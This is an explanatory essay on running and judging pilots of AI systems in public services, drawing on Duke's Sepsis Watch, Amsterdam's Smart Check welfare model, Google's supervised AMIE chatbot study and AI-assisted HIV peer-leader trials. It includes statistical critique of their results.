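Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began a six-month pilot of Sepsis Watch, which estimates the risk of sepsis every hour for adults in the emergency department. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about any patient who is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient.

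*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff from the team that built the system supported the nurses one to one during their shifts for the first two weeks. The team's principle was "we built it, we own it", and a 55-inch screen in its office showed the live application and a summary of the model's output. The system was available 99.34 per cent of the time, which left about 29 hours of downtime in six months. The data also stopped updating once. A busy nurse could easily miss this kind of fault because the screen may look normal.

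The designers had expected the nurse to see a high risk and call the doctor. In practice, nurses began to read the patient's record first so that they could answer the doctor's questions. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call such efforts repair work. The tool disrupted working relationships at the hospital, and the nurses did most of the work of mending them, for example by thinking carefully about how to tell a doctor that a patient was at risk. They also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. PS News (2023) describes the challenge to the usual hierarchy between doctors and nurses as a major issue in this two-year study. Elish and Watkins point out that repair work is often hidden and undervalued.

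Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Nurses often waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they felt confident enough to call, which used up some of the early warning the model was supposed to provide. The hospital's weekly reports included how long patients stayed on the first list, but a long wait there could also have meant that the doctor was busy.

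One doctor complained of getting a call from Sepsis Watch an hour after every order for blood cultures. The model's inputs included tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect an infection, so its alerts may have reflected the doctor's own suspicion. Including these inputs improved the model's measured performance, but a call about an infection the doctor already suspects is only an interruption. Someone who knows both the model's inputs and the doctors' routine is more likely to notice this problem. The interviews cannot show how often doctors got such calls, because all 15 interviewees were volunteers and four had helped design the system.

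Developers do not always have to talk to staff themselves. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the lead statisticians and developers at Duke had little contact with staff in the four weeks before the launch. Doctors and nurses who had helped with the design promoted the system to their colleagues instead. The team thought it important that developers not seem to be telling clinicians how to do their work. Duke also created a full-time post for someone, not necessarily a programmer, to work with clinicians and the other departments involved.

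### Which changes to make, and when

Someone who can repair faults on the spot can also change the system so often that nobody knows what the pilot tested. At Duke, a committee that included nursing, medical and administrative leaders approved every change. In one early change, the Sepsis Watch nurse began telephoning the patient's own nurse instead of a charge nurse who managed new arrivals and was expected to pass the message on. A second version of the application, in January 2019, allowed longer comments and showed the treatments doctors had ordered as well as those patients had received.

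For the X-ray pilot, the team could sort changes by what they might affect.

| Kind of change | Example | When to make it | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a danger | The software attaches rankings to the wrong patients | Return to the ordinary queue at once, and restart after a second person has checked the repair | Keep the incident in the count of harms and near misses |
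| Restores the planned system | The feed stalls or a password expires | The same day | Keep them and record the gap |
| Alters how people work | A new screen layout, or a different person rings patients | In a weekly batch, after the pilot's managers approve it | Restart any count that the change could affect |
| Alters the ranking | A retrained model or a new threshold | After the pilot, unless safety requires it sooner | Treat the result as a new system |

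A repair can accidentally change the ranking. To check for this, the engineer can run the same 100 stored films through the software before and after every repair. If any score changes, the repair belongs in the last row. The hospital should also ask the supplier to turn off automatic updates during the pilot.

Every change needs a log entry with the time, the version numbers before and after, who approved it, which cases it affected and how many hours it took. Version numbers are useful even when the system seems settled. The first live version of Sepsis Watch left out one part of the team's published model. Sendak and colleagues say this made little difference to performance, but someone who had read only the earlier papers would not know what the nurses were using. Duke's one-page fact sheet for clinicians gave the model's version and told them to stop using the model if staff raised concerns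 or if its performance deteriorated because the data or the patients had changed.

For the last few weeks, the team should freeze the system, allowing only repairs and safety changes. Otherwise, too few of the results may come from the final version. Suppose the hospital rewrites its invitation letter after four of the pilot's six weeks. If it calls back ten patients a week, only 20 would receive the new letter. If 80 per cent of them came, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. Running the pilot for four more weeks would raise that number to 60 and reduce the margin to 10 points.

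A system needs a new pilot if a change substantially alters who uses it, which cases it covers, what staff have to do or what it recommends. The new version of PAWS sent rangers over different ground, so it had to be tested on new patrols. Duke's change to the telephone calls was smaller, and a new count of how many patients received their treatments on time would have been enough. If the hospital slightly changed the threshold in its X-ray software, it could run the software silently for a few weeks to see which films are classified differently, then run it live for a short period. The Boston clinic that switched its chatbot to a faster model halfway through its study effectively tested two systems.

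### When the makers hold the pilot together

A pilot may succeed because the system's developers were there to help. If an engineer restarts the feed each morning and reminds radiologists to open the right worklist, the results depend on the engineer as well as the software, and the full trial may not have that help. Staff may also follow the system's ranking more closely while its developer is sitting beside them.

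Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, looked for this effect in another field. They compared 39 pairs of studies, each a pilot and a larger trial of the same or a similar programme on childhood obesity or related matters such as diet and exercise. In 13 pairs, they judged that the pilot had involved extra support for the people running the programme. In 19, they judged that unusually expert people, such as the researchers themselves, had delivered it.

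Beets and colleagues measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit that makes different outcomes comparable. The table shows how the effect changed between the pilot and the larger trial.

| What the pilot had | Change if the larger trial lacked it | Change if the larger trial kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra support | −0.346 (−0.640 to −0.052) | −0.132 (−0.301 to 0.037) |
| Expert delivery | −0.325 (−0.556 to −0.094) | −0.016 (−0.243 to 0.212) |

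The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. A drop of 0.346 is large enough to ruin a trial. A simple two-group trial needs about 84 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.346 smaller, at 0.154, the trial needs nearly 900 in each group.

The intervals are wide, and only four pairs kept the extra support. The comparison also cannot prove that losing the support caused the drop, because these pilots and trials often differed in other ways, such as how long the programme lasted. Although none of this research was on AI, the explanation is plausible for AI pilots, which are often small and close to their developers. Ten of the 13 pilots with extra support were also small, with no more than 100 participants.

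Beets and colleagues describe an American school exercise programme in which consultants made 3,089 visits over two and a half years to give feedback, teach alongside the teachers and solve problems. This came to about 48 hours per school. A later version provided no continuing support at the schools.

Sendak and colleagues estimate that staff spent about 8,000 hours on the whole Sepsis Watch project, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and other trainees. Nurses also supported the project with unplanned work. On an average day before the launch, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven more were at high risk. If a nurse spent ten minutes reading each of their records, that would add three and a half hours of work a day.

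Another hospital may not have nurses with that much time. The 2025 review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later evaluation of the model on data from four emergency departments in a different health system. Such a test can show whether the predictions remain accurate, but not whether the nurses there would do the same work.

### Withdrawing the help in steps

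Keeping developers away from the pilot would avoid this bias, but the team would learn much less about the faults. It is better to let developers help at first, record every hour of their help, and withdraw it before collecting the results that will be used to decide on the full trial. The record should include help from people outside the technical team, such as a radiographer who is good with computers or a manager who coaches colleagues, as some did at the clinics in Kenya.

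Suppose the full trial of the X-ray software will have ten hospitals and one engineer who works 40 hours a week. Each hospital can expect four hours of her time a week, by telephone. The pilot hospital extends its pilot to eight weeks, with about ten reading sessions a week, and reduces its technical support in steps to four hours a week by telephone. The figures in the last column are invented.

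| Weeks | Engineer's help per week | Changes allowed | Sessions in which radiologists kept to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 hours at the hospital | Repairs, and approved changes to screens and routines | 19 of 20 |
| 3–4 | 16 hours at the hospital | The same | 18 of 20 |
| 5 | 8 hours, including one visit | Repairs and safety changes only | 9 of 10 |
| 6–8 | 4 hours by telephone | Repairs and safety changes only | 19 of 30 |

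Radiologists kept to the order in 65 of 80 sessions over the whole pilot, or 81 per cent, which is green under the thresholds suggested earlier. In the last three weeks they did so in 63 per cent of sessions, which is amber. The hospital should base its decision on the later figure, because those weeks most resemble the trial. That figure is a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, but the fall from 92 per cent in the first five weeks is too large to put down to chance alone.

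Use may also have fallen because the novelty wore off or because the last three weeks were unusually busy. The hospital could bring the engineer back for a week to see whether use recovers. If it does, the planners should be able to work out from her log what she was doing that mattered. A script could restart the feed, for example, but reminding radiologists to use the software is harder to automate. The planners could also provide her original level of help throughout the trial. That would take 350 hours a week across ten hospitals, or about nine engineers, and the hospitals could expect the same result from the eventual service only if it had the same support.

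Even the results from the last three weeks may look too good, because radiologists whom the engineer trained in week one still remember what she taught them. To test for this, the hospital could have one or two radiologists start in week six, with only the training that the trial hospitals will receive. The daily check for cancers that the software has ranked too low should continue throughout the pilot without being scaled back, and the budget for the full trial has to cover it too.

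## Letting the output affect people: supervision, comparison and stopping

Before anyone acts on the system's output, the team has to decide who can overrule it, what to compare the results with, and who can stop the pilot. Amsterdam prepared its welfare pilot with unusual care and let outsiders examine it afterwards, but people still disagree about what the results meant.

### What Smart Check was for

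Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Its investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and payments could be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by three news organisations and republished by the Pulitzer Center.

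Smart Check was meant to eventually replace the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real error. As Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

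The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application and flagged those above 0.56.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a colleague investigated, and someone in the income department made the final decision. Income staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained employees not to trust the model too readily.

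The weak point was that the first reviewer knew the model had flagged every application on the pile. A team can guard against this by mixing in some unflagged applications without marking which are which, so the reviewer has to judge each one on its contents. The reviewer would also find some of the errors the model missed.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly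 flag men than women.

Whether a model is biased can depend on the measure. These are the original model's figures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
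| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants. If the true rate of errors differs between two groups, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

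To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 50 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The developers could count each Western case that needed investigating as 1.1 cases and each of the others as 0.9. For non-Western applicants, the weights would be about 0.92 and 1.125. After weighting, 55 per cent of cases in each group would need investigating, so the model would be less likely to treat inputs associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of an error.

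Reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities, and in internal tests the model appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Amsterdam did not notice, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. It also appears to have gone straight from reweighting to the live pilot, whereas the Toronto kidney team ran a second silent trial after retraining its model.

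### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it started in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations.

The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them. Applications flagged by the model were about as likely to deserve investigation as those picked by caseworkers.

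### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

City staff had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent in normal work. Even if a model recognises errors equally well in both settings, a far larger share of its flags can be wrong in normal work.

Let r be the base rate, s the share of true cases that the model catches, and f the share of the remaining applications that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

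sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applications.

| Base rate | True cases | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| 7% | 70 | 42 | 279 | 13% |
| 3% | 30 | 18 | 291 | 6% |

At a base rate of 7 per cent, this model would send 321 people to the enforcement department, while caseworkers would send about 70. For two-thirds of its flags to be right again while it still caught 60 per cent of true cases, the model could wrongly flag only about 2 per cent of the other applications. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce wrong flags, but the model would then have missed more errors.

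Smart Check did better than this invented model, since its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'. One reason may be that past investigations are an unusually hard test. Even the harmless applications in them had looked suspicious to somebody, and ordinary applications should be easier to clear. The true base rate is also unknown, because 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody investigated the rest. Still, wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, so Lighthouse Reports thinks the pilot's threshold was too low, which would have been easy to fix.

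The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the base rate would, if anything, have pushed it the other way. The earlier figures imply that 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants therefore had nothing to investigate, so if the city balanced the wrong flags on similar data, the model had to be nearly a third more likely to flag one of them than a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate. Among ordinary applicants, most people in both groups have nothing to investigate, so the model should have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

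The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was applied to a different mix of applicants. The reviewers' judgement may also have contributed, because the city admitted that deciding which cases were worth investigating was subjective. If reviewers cleared flagged women more readily than flagged men, the model would appear to be biased against women. Like the pilot, the caseworkers' own screening had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

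The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a difference of about 22 per cent. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about 15 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a study would need about 8,600 applications, more than five times as many as the pilot had.

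### How the city lost its comparison

Before the pilot, Amsterdam measured the bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which was unusual and valuable. But the model took over their screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months. For example, if a changed form had led more applicants to make mistakes that summer, the city could not have separated that effect from the model's.

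In the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, a human reviews the same applications as the model, which seems to contradict this. Staff probably did handle every application, but only after the model had labelled it, so their decisions don't show what they would have done without it.

The simplest way to keep a comparison group is to assign applications at random. With 1,600 applications, the model would screen 800 and caseworkers would screen the other 800, flagging about 56 at their usual rate. If the model flagged 80, the city would have good evidence that the model was increasing investigations, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

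Alternatively, caseworkers can screen every application without seeing the model's label. When a caseworker and the model disagree, an enforcement employee who does not know which of them raised the flag decides whether to investigate. This is a more sensitive test because both methods are tested on the same applicants, but the office has to pay for screening twice. With either design, staff should also check the paperwork of a random sample of applications that neither method flagged. Otherwise the office won't know how many errors both methods miss.

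The comparison matters because the existing process may be unfair too. The fraud unit at the Dutch benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis described in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). UWV's board had the analysis for about ten months before journalists reported it. A city also can't rely much on results from elsewhere, because *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems in use in employment and welfare services.

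### Whether Amsterdam should have run the pilot

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was stopping the project, and city council members agreed the following April. Officials can reasonably see this as a test that worked, because the pilot found serious faults after 1,600 applications, before the model was in routine use. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to "see if it was going to work" and was not committed to continuing whatever the results.

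The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more positive about the model. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, but the two may have used different measures. For example, if 40 of the 70 applications that caseworkers flag are fine, and 65 of the 120 that the model flags are fine, the share of wrong flags falls from 57 to 54 per cent, but 25 more people face a needless investigation. The city's stated goal was to reduce the proportion. Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city to run its tests on the confidential data, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

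The Participation Council, the advisory body that represented benefit recipients, thought the pilot should never have run. It had persuaded the developers to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was therefore disproportionate. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

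Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, reached a similar conclusion in November 2023. He recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. He suggested instead building a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Amnesty International goes further and wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now, ahead of a legal ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

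The Council's argument about proportion does not depend on how the model performed. Even an accurate model would have searched the data of many people who had done nothing wrong. A pilot could not settle whether that was proportionate, so the city should have decided this first. The city also had only one practical reason to go live, which was to learn how staff would respond to the model. Otherwise, it could have run the reweighted model silently on the 2023 applications while caseworkers carried on, and had experts recheck the flags as they did in the first test. That would probably have revealed the extra flags and preserved the comparison.

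Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants, before stopping the project and going back to welfare caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, found going back to them the difficult part of the decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

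### A doctor watching every conversation

The Boston test of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, which ran from April to November 2025, had much closer supervision. Each of the 100 patients had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. Seven doctors took turns watching, and none of them saw a patient at the appointment after watching that patient's chat.

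Brodeur and colleagues gave the supervisors four reasons to stop a conversation:

- They were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The team also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working. It reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, and made no changes. A review after ten patients can expose a confusing procedure or a broken video link, but with no incidents in ten conversations, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 26 per cent.

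The supervisors did not need to stop any of the 100 conversations, so the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. They did speak up in three conversations. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected the chatbot's claim that a past operation was still to come. A count of stops alone would have missed these interventions. Two of the three concerned emergencies, so it is too early to conclude that the chatbot could manage without a supervisor.

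The doctors' plans for tests and treatment were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, while independent raters found no significant difference in safety. This comparison was possible because every patient had an ordinary appointment in addition to using the chatbot. However, the doctors could read AMIE's conversation before making their own plans, which may have influenced them. The study also had no group of patients who went without the chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved care.

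The safety result applies to a fairly narrow group. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. Another 14 patients started the study but did not complete it, two of them because a reason to exclude them came up in the chat. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with the chatbot or trying to mislead it.

Having a doctor supervise every conversation live is feasible for 100 patients but would defeat the purpose of a service meant to save doctors' time. A later study could have supervisors watch a random sample live and read the other transcripts before the appointment. It should keep live supervision for any new group, such as pregnant patients, because the first 100 conversations provide almost no evidence about them.

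### Deciding in advance when to stop

In Boston, the person watching could stop a conversation within seconds. In Amsterdam, the alderman acted about three months after the model had processed the last applications, so his decision prevented a second round but did not cut short the first. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was growing by then.

Amsterdam could have had an earlier warning by counting the model's flags in the first week, which takes a few minutes and does not require waiting for investigations to finish. If the pilot lasted three months, it handled roughly 120 applications a week, and caseworkers would normally have flagged about eight of them. At that rate, the probability of 20 or more flags in a week is under one in a thousand, so the city could have made 20 flags in the first week an automatic reason to pause.

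Bias takes longer to measure, and the city set an impossible standard. The alderman stopped the project because the team could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. No pilot of 1,600 applications could do that, and neither could the caseworkers. The team should have stated in advance how large a gap between groups it would accept and how many applications it needed to detect one. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to about 8,000 applications, nearly enough to detect the gap between men and women in the earlier example. The system could have run silently during those months, with caseworkers still doing the screening.

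Someone whose work does not depend on the pilot's success should also have the power to pause it. In a welfare office, this could be a senior caseworker, and a body like the Participation Council could have the right to demand a pause and a written answer. The plan should cover unfinished cases too. When a welfare pilot stops, a caseworker should reread every application under investigation because of a flag, and close the investigation if the application itself contains no reason for one.

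## Deciding whether a pilot justifies a full trial

A pilot gives the team a set of rates, a list of faults and usually a figure for how much better people did with the system. The rates and faults are a much better basis for deciding on a full trial than the improvement figure, although that figure attracts the most attention.

Suppose the X-ray pilot ends with 97 per cent of films in a usable format, 72 per cent of called-back patients attending, radiologists keeping to the software's order in 63 per cent of sessions, and no delayed cancers. Under the criteria suggested earlier, two of these results are green and two are amber. The hospital should not average them into a pass, because one weak result can make a full trial fail, as it would if radiologists ignored the software's order, even if every film were usable.

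For each amber result, the team needs to know the cause and whether any attempted remedy worked. Attendance of 72 per cent is less worrying if it rose to 85 per cent once staff began ringing patients. The team should also check that the trial would still be workable at the low end of each estimate. If 72 per cent of 60 patients attended, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61 per cent.

### The people behind the 184 per cent

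In the Los Angeles pilots, about 70 per cent of the surveyed youth who were not leaders had heard the message in the HEALER and DOSIM pilots, compared with about 27 per cent in the popularity pilot. Yadav and colleagues describe this as a gain of 184 per cent. The two published percentages imply a gain of 159 per cent, so at least one of them must be less precise than it looks.

The numbers of people below are estimates, which assume that leaders and other youth answered the survey at the same rate.

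| Pilot | Enrolled | Trained as leaders | Others surveyed | Others who had heard the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEALER | 62 | 11 | 37 | 26 |
| DOSIM | 56 | 10 | 34 | 24 |
| Popularity | 55 | 11 | 29 | 8 |

If three more people in the popularity pilot had heard the message, the gain would have been about 85 per cent. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 40 to 370 per cent, and even that is too narrow because it treats each person as a separate test of the method. If one talkative leader had dropped out, a whole circle of friends might never have heard the message, so the pilots come closer to providing one observation of each method.

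The pilots also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the software:

- Site and date: Rice and colleagues write in their 2018 pilot paper that the HEALER and popularity groups came from the same drop-in centre, six months apart. The DOSIM pilot was therefore probably at the other of the two service providers.
- Network: HEALER's map had about 27 per cent more of the possible friendships than the popularity map. Two friends of the same person were also much more likely to know each other, with a clustering coefficient of 0.40 compared with 0.23.
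- Follow-up: a smaller share of the popularity group completed the survey.

Yadav and colleagues consider the networks similar enough for a fair comparison. They also have better evidence than the survey for why the popularity rule might do badly. In the popularity pilot, 21 per cent of all the friendships on the map were between two leaders, who had both already heard the message, compared with 8 per cent in the HEALER pilot and 4 per cent in the DOSIM pilot. These figures support the old worry that popular people mostly know one another, and they do not depend on who answered the survey. But they do not show how large the advantage over the popularity rule is, and the gains were far smaller when the team simulated all three methods on the popularity pilot's network.

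The results on HIV testing came from even fewer people. Among youth who had heard the message and had not recently been tested, 37 per cent got a test in the HEALER pilot, 25 per cent in the DOSIM pilot and none in the popularity pilot. *Have You Heard?* (Petering, Rice and colleagues, 2018) reports that 67 per cent of the non-leaders in the HEALER and popularity pilots had already been tested recently at the start. The percentages therefore probably represent about three people of eight, two of eight and none of three. Even if the three in the popularity pilot were as likely to get tested as those in the HEALER pilot, there was about a one in four chance that none of them would.

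Yadav and colleagues credited the programme with every informed person who got tested, although some would have been tested anyway. Petering and colleagues combined the HEALER and popularity pilots and found that the share of non-leaders who had recently been tested rose from 67 to 76 per cent in a month, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Among the leaders, who had spent hours with the staff, the share rose from 68 to 95 per cent.

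### Why large pilot effects tend to shrink

A small pilot can overestimate or underestimate the true effect by chance. Because teams are more likely to run a trial after a good result, the pilots that lead to trials tend to be ones that overestimated it.

Suppose a system raises the share of people who get tested from 30 to 40 per cent. Many teams pilot it, each with 30 people using the system and 30 without it, and go on to a trial only if they see a gain of at least 20 percentage points. About one pilot in four would reach that threshold, and the average gain in those pilots would be about 26 points. A team that expected the same gain in a full trial would plan for about 71 people per group, believing this gave a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. The real chance would be about one in four, because detecting a 10-point gain with 90 per cent probability takes about 470 people per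 group. Unusual support from the developers can inflate a pilot's effect further.

It is safer to size the trial for the smallest benefit that would be worth paying for. If a health department would adopt the system for a gain of 10 points, the trial needs to be able to detect that gain, even if the pilot showed 43. The pilot still helps with this calculation because it shows how many people the team can recruit and keep.

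### The 713-person trial

The full trial compared CHANGE, the popularity rule and a group that researchers only observed. Wilder and colleagues ran each arm once at each of three drop-in centres, at least six months apart, which gave nine networks of 54 to 96 young people each. They could not assign individuals at random, because leaders talk to everyone around them. Rice and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental in their preliminary report.

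The clearest result was for anal sex without a condom in the past month, which carries a high risk of HIV.

| Group | At the start | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHANGE | 69 of 253 (27%) | 31 of 171 (18%) | 27 of 154 (18%) |
| Popularity | 69 of 205 (34%) | 43 of 124 (35%) | 26 of 108 (24%) |
| Observation only | 54 of 251 (22%) | 37 of 176 (21%) | 36 of 152 (24%) |

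The researchers analysed these figures with odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of people who report it divided by the number who do not. In the CHANGE group the odds were 69/184, or 0.375, at the start and 27/127, or 0.21, after three months. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives an odds ratio of 0.57. In the observation group the odds rose slightly, for an odds ratio of 1.13. Dividing 0.57 by 1.13 gives 0.50, so the odds in the CHANGE group halved relative to the observation group. A result of 1 would have meant no difference. Odds ratios look more dramatic than changes in shares and should not be read as such. In the CHANGE group the odds fell by 43 per cent, but the share of people reporting it fell by 36 per cent.

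After adjusting for differences between the groups, Rice and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.69 for CHANGE compared with observation only (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98). For the popularity rule it was 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17). These ratios seem to describe the change from one survey to the next, since 0.69 multiplied by itself is 0.48, close to the 0.50 in the raw data. The result for CHANGE stayed almost the same when the researchers adjusted for the leaders' own behaviour, so that behaviour alone does not explain it.

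### Whether CHANGE beat the popularity rule

Only the CHANGE result is statistically significant, since its interval excludes 1 and the popularity rule's does not. That difference in significance is not enough to conclude that CHANGE works and the popularity rule doesn't. Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth*, contrast the two results in this way and conclude that the algorithm chooses leaders better.

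Each result compares a method with observation only, so the two results don't show that one method is better than the other. Dividing 0.69 by 0.80 compares the methods with each other and gives 0.86. Allowing for the shared observation group, the interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.3, so CHANGE could be a good deal better than the popularity rule or somewhat worse. The raw shares are just as inconclusive. Over three months, the share reporting condomless anal sex fell by about 10 percentage points in both groups. The percentages in the preliminary report's abstract differ somewhat from those in its table, but they imply similar falls of 10 and 9 points.

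The better argument for CHANGE is that it may work faster. Nearly all of its improvement came in the first month, when the popularity group had not improved. In the 2021 paper, a direct comparison of the methods over that month gives an odds ratio of 0.43, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.97. A faster effect would be valuable at a centre where most clients leave within six months, and an algorithm that spreads leaders across separate circles should produce one. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. They could have made 27 such comparisons, from three pairs of groups, three pairs of survey dates and three behaviours, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

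Later work on the same data makes the explanation less convincing. In *Effects of a Three-Group Social Network Intervention on Sexual Health Conversations*, DiGuiseppi, Davis and colleagues (2023) looked at how many people each participant had talked to about HIV, testing, condoms and preventive medication. The number rose under both CHANGE and the popularity rule, with no significant difference between them, and the rise did not explain the change in condomless sex. CHANGE might still have brought conversations to more isolated groups, which an average would not show.

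### How far to trust the trial

The trial has several other weaknesses, and some of them matter more than the choice between the two methods.

All the behavioural results come from what young people told the researchers. Rice and colleagues argue in the preliminary report that any tendency to under-report risk should be similar across the groups, although they cannot guarantee it. But the groups with peer leaders had just spent weeks hearing that they should use condoms, so they probably felt more pressure to say they did. The survey also asked most participants about their last encounter with each recent partner, but asked the first popularity group how often they had used condoms over the past month. Someone who had skipped a condom once but used one the last time would count as having taken a risk only under the earlier, past-month question, which may have raised the popularity group's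 starting figure.

Missing answers are a bigger problem. If the CHANGE group had followed the same trend as the observation group, about 46 of the 154 people surveyed at three months would have reported condomless anal sex, instead of 27. The apparent benefit is therefore about 19 people, but 99 members of the CHANGE group did not answer that survey. Loss was even heavier in the popularity group, and the people who dropped out tended to know less about HIV and use the centres less.

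The number of networks is another concern. The published analysis adjusts for the centre but treats the participants as largely independent, although they were meant to influence one another. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per network and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between networks. With about 50 people per network and a ρ of only 0.01, the variance rises by half and the interval for CHANGE becomes 0.45 to 1.05, so the result would no longer be significant. Three centres are also very few for comparing methods. If CHANGE and the popularity rule were equally good, CHANGE would come out ahead at all three centres by chance one time in eight.

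The 2021 paper's abstract makes the evidence look stronger than this. It gives a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of CHANGE on condomless anal sex, but the paper's table gives 0.03. The abstract also reports a significant overall fall over time, for which the table gives a p-value of 0.72.

The peer leaders were supposed to promote HIV testing, but the trial found no benefit beyond the leaders themselves. In the first month, the share with a recent test rose from 74 to 82 per cent under CHANGE, from 67 to 80 per cent under the popularity rule, and from 73 to 81 per cent with no leaders. Rice and colleagues suggest that being asked about testing may itself prompt people to get a test. In the pilots, HEALER had seemed to prompt over a third of informed, untested youth to get a test, and the popularity rule none. A comparison group without peer leaders in the pilots would probably have shown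 how much testing was rising anyway.

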